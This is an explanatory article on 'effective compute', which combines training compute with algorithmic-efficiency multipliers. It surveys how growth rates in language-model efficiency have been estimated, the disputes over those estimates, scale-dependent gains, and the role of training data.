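# Effective compute: combining hardware growth and algorithmic efficiency to measure AI progress

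## What effective compute means and what it counts

Effective compute measures how much computing went into training an AI model, adjusted for how efficient the training method was. It equals the amount of arithmetic in the training run multiplied by an efficiency factor. That factor is how many times as much arithmetic an older reference method would need to reach the same result. People who forecast AI progress use effective compute to put bigger budgets, faster chips and better algorithms on one scale.

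### Training compute and its growth

Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A language model is essentially a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training feeds the model text and adjusts the parameters slightly so that it better predicts the next piece of text, called a token. Three English words make about four tokens, according to the statistics site Our World in Data. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, which is its training compute. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

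More compute buys lower error, at a rate that researchers can fit with a formula called a scaling law. The best known comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who published it in 2022 with a model named Chinchilla. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, use it in this form, where L is the model's prediction error, or loss:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

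The 1.69 is a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly. The second term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text. If the developer splits compute optimally between model size and training text, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the error above the floor, so halving that error takes about 90 times as much compute.

The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard that the research organisation Epoch AI last updated on 5 November 2026. The largest training run for which Epoch AI gives an estimate is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, well over a thousand times the compute used to train GPT-3.

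Growth in training compute comes from higher spending and better chip performance per dollar. The cost of training rises 3.5× a year, and chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49× a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these give 5.2× a year, close to the observed total. An earlier Epoch AI analysis split the growth differently and found that each year developers used 1.69× as many chips, ran them 1.53× as long, and had chips that were 1.41× as fast. These three factors multiply to only 3.6×, against the 4.2× that Epoch measured directly, because some models lack data for one factor or another. The growth in training cost already includes spending on longer runs, so run length is not a further factor to multiply by cost.

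The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, more slowly than the compute used in frontier training runs. If both trends hold, frontier runs will have to use a growing share of the world's chips or run for longer.

### One curve shifted to the left

Better methods are the other way to get more from a training run. Imagine a chart with training compute along the bottom, on a logarithmic axis where each step is a factor of ten, and capability up the side. Someone trains a series of models with the reference method, small to large, and joins the points into a rising curve. Then they do the same with a better method. The new curve reaches each level of capability with less compute, so it lies further left. The factor between the two is the efficiency multiplier, and Epoch AI, in its newsletter, gives the usual definition:

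effective compute = efficiency multiplier × training compute

In other words, effective compute is the amount that the reference method would have needed to do equally well.

GPT-3 was a very large model trained on rather little text. In the formula above, its limited size adds 0.06 to the loss and its limited data adds 0.25. A model with 15 billion parameters, trained on about 1.2 trillion tokens, would reach the same loss with about 1 × 10²³ FLOP, so changing the split between parameters and data has an efficiency multiplier of about three. If a later run uses 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a method three times as efficient as the reference, it counts as 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute. The reference has to be stated, because the same run counts as 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP when measured against its own method.

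A single multiplier is enough only if the two curves are parallel on a logarithmic compute axis, so that the new curve is the old one shifted sideways by the same distance at every height. Gundlach and colleagues define a function f(C) so that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. The single multiplier is the special case where f is constant. If the error above the floor follows a power law, A × C^(−α), the multiplier is constant only if both methods have the same exponent α and differ only in A. Researchers often assume a constant multiplier because they lack evidence, as Epoch AI's staff did in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), but newer experiments cast doubt on this assumption for some of the largest advances.

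When the condition holds, the two growth rates multiply. Suppose training compute grows 5× a year and efficiency 3× a year. After one year there is five times as much compute and each unit does three times as much, so effective compute has grown 15×. Logarithms turn that product into a sum. A factor of 5 is 0.70 orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten) and a factor of 3 is 0.48, for a total of about 1.2 OOMs a year. Over four years that is 4.7 OOMs, or a factor of about 50,000. The 3× figure is a round number for the example; a writer in Epoch AI's newsletter gives a personal best guess of around 10×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×.

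Growth rates also add within the efficiency factor. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) define "effective parameters" and "effective data" in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Because compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, they add the growth rates of the two to get the growth rate of effective compute. A method that makes each parameter worth two old ones and each token worth one and a half old ones multiplies effective compute by three.

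Effective compute also limits how long a training run should last. A developer who wants the best model by a given date can start now, or wait and start with better chips and algorithms. If these improve at a combined continuous rate g, and a run can use only what was available when it began, then a run of length t delivers effective compute in proportion to t × e^(−gt), which peaks at t = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3× a year and chip price-performance 1.35×, so g is the natural logarithm of 4.05, about 1.4, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 14 months. Frontier runs have been getting 1.4× longer each year and would reach the limit around 2027 if that trend continued. After that, longer runs would no longer add to growth in training compute, which would slow unless developers added chips faster.

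### Origins in image recognition

The calculation goes back to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), a paper by two OpenAI researchers. It compared later networks with AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the test pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Hernandez and Brown trained later networks, mostly from open-source code, until each one matched that score, and counted the FLOP used. By 2019 the best network, EfficientNet, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, because it needed 22 times fewer passes through the training pictures and each pass took half the arithmetic. Efficiency had doubled every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law, the historical trend in chip improvement, would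 have given a factor of 11.

Hernandez and Brown then multiplied the growth in compute by the gain in efficiency. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and efficiency on their measure had risen 25-fold by 2018, so they estimated that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. The baseline was 2012 methods scaled up with more compute, parameters and data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that." OpenAI compared the adjustment to correcting dollars for inflation, since a fixed amount of compute could do more in 2019 than in 2012. Hernandez and Brown called the 7.5 million-fold estimate more speculative than the rest of their paper, and it is, because the 25-fold gain comes from labelling photographs, while the large training runs they had in mind included AlphaZero, which plays Go.

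The 44-fold figure is a sound measurement of one score on one test, but a weak guide to the efficiency of AI training in general, because it depends on the accuracy threshold and the benchmark. AlexNet reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and Hernandez and Brown note that the measured gain would have been 30-fold if training had stopped there. Epoch AI raised the general objection when it presented its own study of a hundred vision models, Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022). An old model can reach an easy threshold with a little more compute, so better algorithms seem to matter little, but it might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard one, so algorithms seem to explain nearly everything. Epoch found that the choice of threshold alone could change the estimated pace of progress about tenfold. Results also vary by benchmark.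 In machine translation, Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold saving in three years, a much faster pace than for images.

### Where hardware ends and algorithms begin

All these figures count operations, not hours or dollars. A chip's specification gives its peak speed, but real training runs reach only part of it, called utilisation, because chips spend time waiting for data. Better software can raise utilisation. Gundlach and colleagues point out that FlashAttention, which reorganises one step of a language model's arithmetic, saves time and energy without changing the number of FLOP. The definition above counts this gain as compute rather than algorithmic progress, because the same chips deliver more FLOP per day but each result still takes as many. Hernandez and Brown did not include such gains in their figure of 44, and they list the omission as one reason the figure could be too low.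 In the 22 models for which Epoch AI had figures, utilisation rose by only about 1.1× a year.

Number formats also complicate the count. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) compares chips at 32-bit precision, which holds about seven decimal places, although newer chips often run faster at lower precision. A simple FLOP count treats an 8-bit multiplication and a 32-bit one as equal. Epoch AI scores chips by operations per second times the number of bits, so a chip that doubles its speed by halving its bits gets the same score. Epoch AI's figure of 1.49× a year therefore leaves out what developers gain from using lower precision, and the close match between 3.5 × 1.49 and the fivefold growth of training compute is partly luck.

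Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, warns that such gains are easily counted twice. Suppose a company uses its chips at 60% of peak. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and utilisation drops to 40%. Its engineers then write better software and bring utilisation back to 60%. They may well record a 1.5× improvement in algorithms, but the only lasting change is the larger number of chips. Multiplying the growth in chips by 1.5 therefore overstates the total by half. In Byrnes's second example, a company buys chips that support a coarser number format, and its staff make training work in that format. The saving is real, but it can be counted both as better hardware and as a better algorithm.

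Effective compute is H × p × u × m, where H is chip-hours, p is peak FLOP per chip-hour, u is utilisation and m is the efficiency multiplier. The usual split groups H × p × u as training compute and leaves m as efficiency. An alternative groups H × p as hardware resources and u × m as hardware efficiency. It suits an analyst who cares about scarce chips, and who might count an hour on Nvidia's H100 as 7.9 hours on the older V100 because its peak speed is 7.9 times as high. Both splits give the same total, but multiplying training compute from the first by hardware efficiency from the second counts utilisation twice.

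Byrnes suspects that something like this explains an estimate by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who guessed in 2025 that efficiency was growing about 4× a year. Amodei's idea of a "compute multiplier" includes ways of running a model more efficiently on the same hardware. It is unclear how much of the 4× comes from these, and Byrnes admits he has no experience training language models.

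Byrnes also applied his categories to a real case. Nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 took 32 chips running for a week at $8 an hour each, or about $43,000. Nanochat costs $73 to train, roughly 600 times less after seven years. Byrnes roughly splits that reduction as follows.

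| Source of the saving | Factor | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | Compute per dollar |
| Optimisation for the particular chips and set-up | 2.5× | Compute per dollar |
| Better learning algorithm | 5× | Efficiency multiplier |
| Better training data | 8× | Efficiency multiplier |

The four factors are guesses that Byrnes chose to fit a known total, and he did not check them in detail. The data factor also depends on the test used, since nanochat learned from educational text and GPT-2 from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Even so, the split shows how much the growth rate depends on which factors are counted. If the whole 600-fold saving counts as algorithmic progress, efficiency grew about 2.5× a year. Excluding hardware and optimisation leaves a 40-fold saving, or 1.7× a year. The learning algorithm alone accounts for less than 1.3× a year.

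## How the growth of algorithmic efficiency is measured

The nanochat example compares only two models. To find a general growth rate, researchers need the training compute, capability and release date of many models. They can then fit one formula to all the data, or choose a level of capability and track how the least training compute needed to reach it changes over time. Staff at AI companies, who can see their own experiments, sometimes give estimates of the rate too.

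### A scaling law that improves with time

The standard estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which covers 231 models from 2012 to 2023. Its measure of capability is each model's error in predicting three standard collections of text, two of them from Wikipedia. The paper starts from a scaling law like the one in the previous section and assumes that each parameter and each token becomes more useful at a steady exponential rate. After t years, N parameters and D tokens are worth

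N_eff = N × e^(g_N × t) and D_eff = D × e^(g_D × t)

Putting these into the scaling law gives

L = E + (A / N^α) × e^(−α × g_N × t) + (B / D^β) × e^(−β × g_D × t)

Here E is the floor, and A, B, α and β are constants. The two error terms shrink every year even if N and D never change. The fit gives the exponents, α and β, and the yearly rates at which the terms shrink, α × g_N and β × g_D. Dividing each rate by its exponent gives g_N and g_D, the growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency.

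Since training compute is 6 × N × D, effective compute is

6 × N_eff × D_eff = 6 × N × D × e^((g_N + g_D) × t)

The efficiency multiplier is the exponential factor, so its growth rate is g_N + g_D. The compute needed for a given result halves every ln 2 / (g_N + g_D) years. For example, if parameter efficiency doubled every 24 months and data efficiency every 12, the compute needed would halve every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

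The preferred fit gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Rounded to eight months, this means efficiency grows 2.8× a year, and the interval corresponds to growth of about 1.8× to 6.4× a year. The researchers tried about 90 versions of the formula and tested how well each predicted models left out of the fit. The ten best versions together gave a median of 7.8 months, so the central estimate does not depend much on the exact formula.

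The paper also divides the improvement in prediction between scaling and algorithms. It uses Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Scaling accounts for 60–95% of the improvement and algorithms for 5–40%. The algorithms' share was larger in the early years. More efficient algorithms contributed about 41% of the improvement from a simple recurrent network of 2012 to an improved one of 2016, but only 7% of the improvement from a 2018 transformer (the design behind most current language models) to GPT-3. The most likely reason for the decline is that spending on compute rose sharply, since the fit shows no slowdown in algorithmic progress after 2018.

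This division is rough because researchers adopted better methods and larger budgets at the same time, so their effects cannot be cleanly separated in the data. The fit also combines gains from better text with gains from better use of the same text, and it covers only pre-training, the first large pass over text.

### Differences between laboratories

The formula assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that this is hard to believe and can bias the result, because laboratories decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. If those with the best methods also collect the most data, the estimate of β includes some of the benefit of better methods and is too high. The estimated growth rate, which has β in its denominator, is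 then too low. The opposite happens if laboratories with better methods collect less data because they can lead the field with less.

Whitfill simulated both cases with a true growth rate of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between data and the quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

Some evidence suggests that the published rate is too high. Experiments that hold algorithms fixed put β at about 0.37, while the fit to published models puts it at about 0.04. The growth rate is calculated by dividing by β, so if the fitted value is nine times too small, the rate is nine times too high. Correcting the exponential rate, not the yearly multiplier, by this factor would lengthen the halving time from eight months to six years and reduce growth from 2.8× a year to about 1.1×.

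Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first-pass estimate, and it is probably too large. The preferred fit leaves out the floor E, whereas the experiments measure how fast the error above the floor falls. Leaving out the floor makes both β and the yearly shrinkage smaller, so the ratio between them changes much less. *Algorithmic progress in language models* tested this and found that including the floor made no practical difference to the halving time.

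The statistical uncertainty has grown too. The later conference version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* still gives a halving time of about eight months, but with an interval from 2 to 22 months, which means efficiency could be growing by anywhere from 1.5× to 64× a year. The formula used for the estimate still treats all laboratories alike.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) measures efficiency separately for each major developer. It fits a formula with an efficiency term for each one to the scores of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The paper estimates that DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much from its compute as small developers do, and Microsoft about 60 times as much.

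After allowing for these differences, Mertens and colleagues find that methods shared across the field became 7.5 times as efficient between the first and last of their three periods. The midpoints of those periods are about 19 months apart, which implies a gain of roughly 3.5× a year. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the gain between the periods was 11-fold. These results make a ninefold overestimate look less likely, although they cover later years and use a different measure of capability. They do not remove the bias entirely, because the formula holds each developer's advantage constant, while a company may improve its methods and then change how much compute it uses. Efficiency also varies within companies. After the same adjustments, a model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

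### The cheapest model at a given capability

The other method doesn't need a scaling law. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) paper *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher applied it to models from 2023 to 2025. Scher took capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and training compute from Epoch AI. For each of several scores, Scher listed the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then drew a line through their training compute over time on a logarithmic scale. The slope is the rate at which the compute needed to reach that score fell.

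The median slope was 16× a year. An average weighted toward the scores Scher trusted most was about 60×. Scher expected 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

The slopes for individual scores varied widely, from about 2× to 30,000× a year, because each line passes through only a few models, some released close together. In an extreme case given by Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. Compounded over twelve months, that would be a gain of 5¹², or more than 200 million times, which is clearly a poor measure of a year of research. Errors in the compute figures also affect the slopes, because a model whose compute is underestimated can set the trend, while one whose compute is overestimated usually drops out of the line.

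One objection was that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 account for the high rate. Many people believe that their developers used a great deal of compute to make up for weaker methods. A line that starts with such a model falls steeply as soon as a more efficient developer catches up. When Scher repeated the analysis without these two models, the median stayed at 16× and the weighted average fell from 57× to 44×, so the two models do not explain the high rate. Still, it is easier to improve on an inefficient model than on an efficient one, and a single average does not show this difference.

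Scher also compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen series. Qwen3-30B-A3B appeared about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and performed better with about a tenth of the training compute, which implies an efficiency gain of about 40× a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, so it takes more compute to use, which offsets part of the saving in training.

Estimates from other data are also high and vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applied nearly the same method to ten bands of capability and found rates from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×. Mertens and colleagues tracked the least compute needed for a modest score on MMLU-Pro. This compute requirement fell 50-fold in roughly two years among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when they included small developers.

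### Catch-up and the frontier

All these figures measure the catch-up rate, which is how fast the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. This rate helps predict how soon smaller developers will be able to train a model like today's best. Predicting how good the best models will become requires knowing how fast efficiency grows at the frontier. That is harder to measure because it depends on how much compute older methods would need to match the newest models, and nobody has trained models with older methods at that scale.

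Catch-up is probably faster, partly because of distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of the larger model's performance and took 3% of the compute used to train the original. The larger model has to exist first, so distillation does much more to reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities than to create new ones.

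The main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves out models known to be distilled and concentrates on the most capable ones. It uses the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one capability score. The paper assumes that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb, a developer can reach the same capability with e^(Δb/k) times less compute. To estimate k, the researchers used three families of Meta's Llama models, each with four models of different sizes and a common training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so efficiency grew by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year.

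Twelve models from one company therefore determine k, and small changes in k greatly change the estimated growth rate. Llama 2 has a k of 0.20, which gives about 4× a year, while Llama 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which gives about 20×. Across all three families, the uncertainty ranges from 1× to 50×. Estimating k from every model with known compute gives a much lower rate, about 2.7×. This is probably too low, because larger models also tend to be newer and have better algorithms, which makes compute look more useful than it is. Tracking the models with the best algorithms and data, instead of the most capable ones, raises the central estimate to 9×.

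Compute seems to matter more at the frontier than below it. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the performance of the best models to training compute. However, their comparison starts below the true frontier. The best early model in their data is Llama 2 70B, but the stronger GPT-4 was already available.

### Company figures and post-training

Companies know their own training compute and can run the same experiment with old and new methods, but they publish few results. Amodei's guess of about 4× a year implies a halving time of six months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares it with two similar estimates, the eight months from published language models and about seven and a half months from a study of open-model prices. The agreement is weaker than it looks because the eight-month estimate concerns pre-training, while the other concerns the cost of running a finished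 model. Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure includes some of both.

Public data are poorest for post-training, which includes the reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason step by step. Developers rarely disclose how much compute this stage uses. *Algorithmic progress in language models* leaves it out. Studies that use benchmark scores include some of the benefit of post-training, but often count only the compute used in pre-training. This made little difference when post-training was a small part of total compute. For a model such as Grok 4, which used a lot of compute in post-training, leaving out that compute makes efficiency look better than it was.

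Epoch AI reports that the gain from early reasoning models was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in training compute on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MATH, a set of competition problems. Careful reasoning helps on both tests, so the gain on other work may be smaller. This was also a one-time gain, not a yearly rate, and it depends partly on the extra compute these models use when answering. Earlier research put the gain from most individual post-training techniques at 5× to 30×. Anthropic's safety policy gives a rate of 3× a year for post-training, but describes it as an informal estimate and gives no reasoning for it.

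### The range of estimates

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) gives the newest pooled estimate, about 2.5× a year (0.92 in natural log terms), with a range from 1.5× to 7.5×. Tadepalli is mainly interested in how fast the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls, so the main source is the falling price of open models, adjusted for better hardware. That source alone gives 3.2× a year. Three estimates of training efficiency bring the pooled figure down.

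| Source | What becomes cheaper | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training to a given prediction error | About 2.8× (1.5× to 64×) |
| Mertens and colleagues | Training to a given test score, counting only shared progress | About 3.5× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training to a given capability, measured among the most capable models | About 6× (1× to 50×) |
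| MIRI | Training to a given capability, by whichever model is cheapest | 16× to 60× |
| Tadepalli | Mainly running a model at a given level of performance | About 2.5× (1.5× to 7.5×) |

Reports for policymakers can therefore give very different estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, depending on which studies they cite. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) relies on one study from 2024 and gives 2× to 6× a year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, also cites newer studies and gives 3× to 60× a year.

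Anson Ho, who worked on both of the Epoch AI studies in the table, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's newsletter in 2026. Ho's best guess, given in the previous section, is growth of 10× a year across all training, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Over four years, growth of 2× a year would multiply effective compute by 16, growth of 10× by 10,000 and growth of 50× by about 6 million. Ho describes the evidence as shoddy but thinks growth of several times a year is likely, because different methods and individual comparisons both suggest it. For instance, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and did much better on a broad knowledge test, which suggests growth of 2× to 5× a year.

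The estimates differ partly because they measure different things, as the table shows, and partly because so few models have reliable compute figures that a handful can determine the result. Developers also tune newer models to popular benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is in ordinary use. Some of the difference may reflect a real speedup from the rise of post-training, since the highest estimates cover only recent years. Nearly all the estimates assume a constant efficiency multiplier. When Gundlach and colleagues tested old and new methods side by side in small runs, the total gain was far smaller than the published trends imply.

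## Whether better algorithms can stand in for more compute

Multiplying training compute by an efficiency multiplier treats the two as interchangeable. A method that is ten times as efficient counts the same as ten times more compute, regardless of the size of the training run or the model's purpose. This equivalence is only approximate, but forecasters rely on it when they add orders of magnitude from chips to orders of magnitude from research.

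### Gains that grow or shrink with scale

If two methods have different scaling exponents, the multiplier changes with the size of the run. Suppose the error above the floor is A_old × C^(−α_old) with the old method and A_new × C^(−α_new) with the new one, where C is training compute. To find how much compute the old method needs to match a new run of size C, set the two errors equal and solve. Dividing the answer by C gives the efficiency multiplier:

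m(C) = (A_old / A_new)^(1/α_old) × C^(α_new/α_old − 1)

If a new method's scaling exponent is 1.1 times the old one's, the factor m by which it reduces the compute needed grows as C^0.1, where C is training compute. A method that saves a factor of 10 at 10²⁰ FLOP then saves a factor of about 25 at 10²⁴ FLOP, because 10,000^0.1 is about 2.5. If training compute grows 5× a year, measured efficiency would rise 17% a year without any new research.

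Gundlach and colleagues looked for such differences by training small transformers and LSTMs with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network that reads text one token at a time and was the standard design for language models before the transformer appeared in 2017. Error above the floor fell with compute C as C^(−0.093) for transformers and C^(−0.067) for LSTMs, so each tenfold increase in compute more than doubles the transformer's advantage. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to get within 3.4 of the floor, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5.

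The other large improvement that depends on scale corrected a mistake about how to divide compute between model size and training text. OpenAI's 2020 scaling law, known as the Kaplan law, implied that developers should put most of their extra compute into larger models. The Chinchilla law of 2022 showed that they should increase training text just as fast as model size. Gundlach and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to compare the two recipes. At about 10²⁰ FLOP, they do almost equally well. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a 2023 training budget, the newer recipe is 3.7 times as efficient, and at 10²⁶ FLOP their formula gives a factor of roughly 100. It is unclear how many developers followed the Kaplan recipe.

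At the 2023 budget, the extrapolated gains are 352× from the move from LSTMs to transformers, 3.7× from the Chinchilla correction and 2.6× from the other changes, for a total of about 3,360×. The first two gains depend on scale and make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. By contrast, *Algorithmic progress in language models* attributes only about 20% of its 22,000× total gains to the transformer. In small runs, all the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave a combined gain of less than 10×. Even with mixture-of-experts models included, they estimate total progress at 10¹⁶ FLOP to be perhaps 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's law would give in ten years.

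The 3,360× figure is uncertain because it relies on extrapolating about five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM experiments, which stop below 10¹⁷ FLOP. Making the gap between the exponents 25% smaller or larger changes the total to as little as 485× or as much as 35,860×, even if the curves still match the measured error at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs, and better tuning might narrow the gap. The finding that two changes account for most of the gain is more reliable, since it held under all of these variations.

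Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses the first version of the same study, which extrapolated to 2025, to show how much of the efficiency gain depends on growing compute. In that version, efficiency rose 21,400× between 2017 and 2025. If every run had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain would have been 155×, with a halving time of about 13 months instead of 7. Almost all of the 155× comes from the switch to transformers.

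Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, are probably also scale-dependent improvements. Gundlach and colleagues used a constant gain of 2× from earlier research. But Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group and found that the advantage over ordinary "dense" models grows with compute. They predicted that one design would give a compute saving of more than 7× at 10²² FLOP, then built a model with that design. It has 17.5 billion parameters but uses only 0.85 billion for each token, and it did slightly better than a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens.

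Some algorithmic gains shrink as models get larger. An optimiser is the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training, and the usual choice is AdamW. Ma (2025) compared ten optimisers in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* and found that the fastest gave a 1.4× speedup over AdamW in models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1× in models with 1.2 billion. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale.

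In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) sorted innovations into compute-dependent and compute-independent ones and tested several in nanoGPT, an open-source version of GPT-2. Three changes that they class as compute-independent gave a combined gain of 3.5× in a model with about 50 million parameters, but only 1.8× in one with about 110 million. Two changes to attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another, lowered compute efficiency in the smaller model, but only slightly in the larger one. The evidence is weak because they tested only two model sizes and stopped training long before the models had finished improving. The figures for the larger model are also inconsistent. With each attention change, it ended with lower error than the baseline, which should give a multiplier of at least one under the paper's definition, but the paper reports 0.93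 and 0.96.

The gains from separate changes may also fail to multiply. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains from individual changes and expected a modern transformer to be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM in small runs, but they measured a gain of 7.9 times. For four changes made to the transformer since 2017, they expected 3.55 times and measured 1.33. They suspect that removing one component from a modern model does extra damage because the other components work best with it. A company that adds up the orders of magnitude from each of its innovations could therefore overstate its progress considerably.

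### One set of models, two growth rates

When the gains from a better algorithm depend on scale, the measured growth in efficiency depends on which method the algorithm is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a series of mixture-of-experts transformers with more and more compute but never changes the method. Efficiency relative to LSTMs grows 63% a year, because the transformer's lead widens with each larger run. But every model in the series is twice as efficient as a dense transformer, so efficiency relative to dense transformers doesn't grow at all. After four years, the growth factor for effective compute is seven times larger when LSTMs are the reference than when dense transformers are, although the models are the same.

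The 0% figure assumes a constant 2× gain from mixture-of-experts models. If Tian and colleagues are right, efficiency would also grow relative to dense transformers, but still because of larger training runs and not new ideas. A fast historical rate of efficiency growth measured against an old method therefore does not guarantee any gain over current models.

A new paradigm could make the two scales diverge much further. Suppose someone invents a kind of AI that improves as much with each doubling of compute as today's models do with a thousandfold increase. Two doublings would then bring as much progress as a millionfold increase does now. Effective compute would grow by six orders of magnitude measured against today's methods, but by only 0.6 measured within the new paradigm. A forecaster who used the second scale would see little growth in effective compute during a huge rise in capability.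 If no amount of compute could bring the old method to the new level, the multiplier against it would be undefined.

### How much of the gain comes from data

The efficiency multiplier usually includes gains from better training data, so "algorithmic progress" is a slightly misleading name for it. An experiment published in September 2026 measured the effects of data and algorithms separately for pre-training. The researchers trained models on combinations of seven open model recipes, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo 2 in 2025, and seven public text collections from the same period. Prediction errors on different collections are not comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, replacing the oldest data with the newest made training 12.0 times as efficient, and replacing the oldest recipe with the newest made it 3.7 times as efficient.

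These gains do not simply multiply either. Changing data and recipe together raised efficiency 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12.0× and 3.7× would give about 44×. The experiment was also limited because each combination in the full grid had only one training run and the researchers could tune few settings. Tests of coding or problem-solving would probably favour different data. The runs were tiny by current standards, and some improvements to model recipes matter mainly in large runs.

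Careful data selection may matter less in large runs, because a large model has the capacity to learn from poor text without losing much performance. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on 670 million tokens of raw web text and on filtered versions of it, the strictest of which kept only 2.1% of the text. The raw text gave the worst results when compute was low, but the best when there was enough compute to train large models on the same text many times. For a web collection of 240 trillion tokens, they estimate that training on unfiltered text could become the best choice at about 10³⁰ FLOP. That is some 2,000 times the compute used for Grok 4, so filtering should still help in today's largest runs.

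The best filter loosens well before that point. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found that the best share of text to keep grows with compute, C, as C^0.25 in one web collection and C^0.14 in another. With a hundred times as much compute, the best share is about 3.2 times as large in the first collection and 1.9 times as large in the second. A filter chosen in small experiments would therefore throw away too much text in a large run.

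Results from larger models also suggest that data matters a great deal. Alibaba's Qwen3 models, from 2025, have nearly the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, but perform far better on benchmarks. The most likely reason is that Llama 2 learned mostly from web pages, while Qwen3's training included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and questions aimed at the skills that benchmarks measure. Epoch AI's newsletter points out that leading AI companies spend billions of dollars on data, and that models improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

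Not all the evidence agrees. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study that compared web datasets at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. Most of the older datasets were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, but the study's own new dataset was reportedly ten times more efficient.

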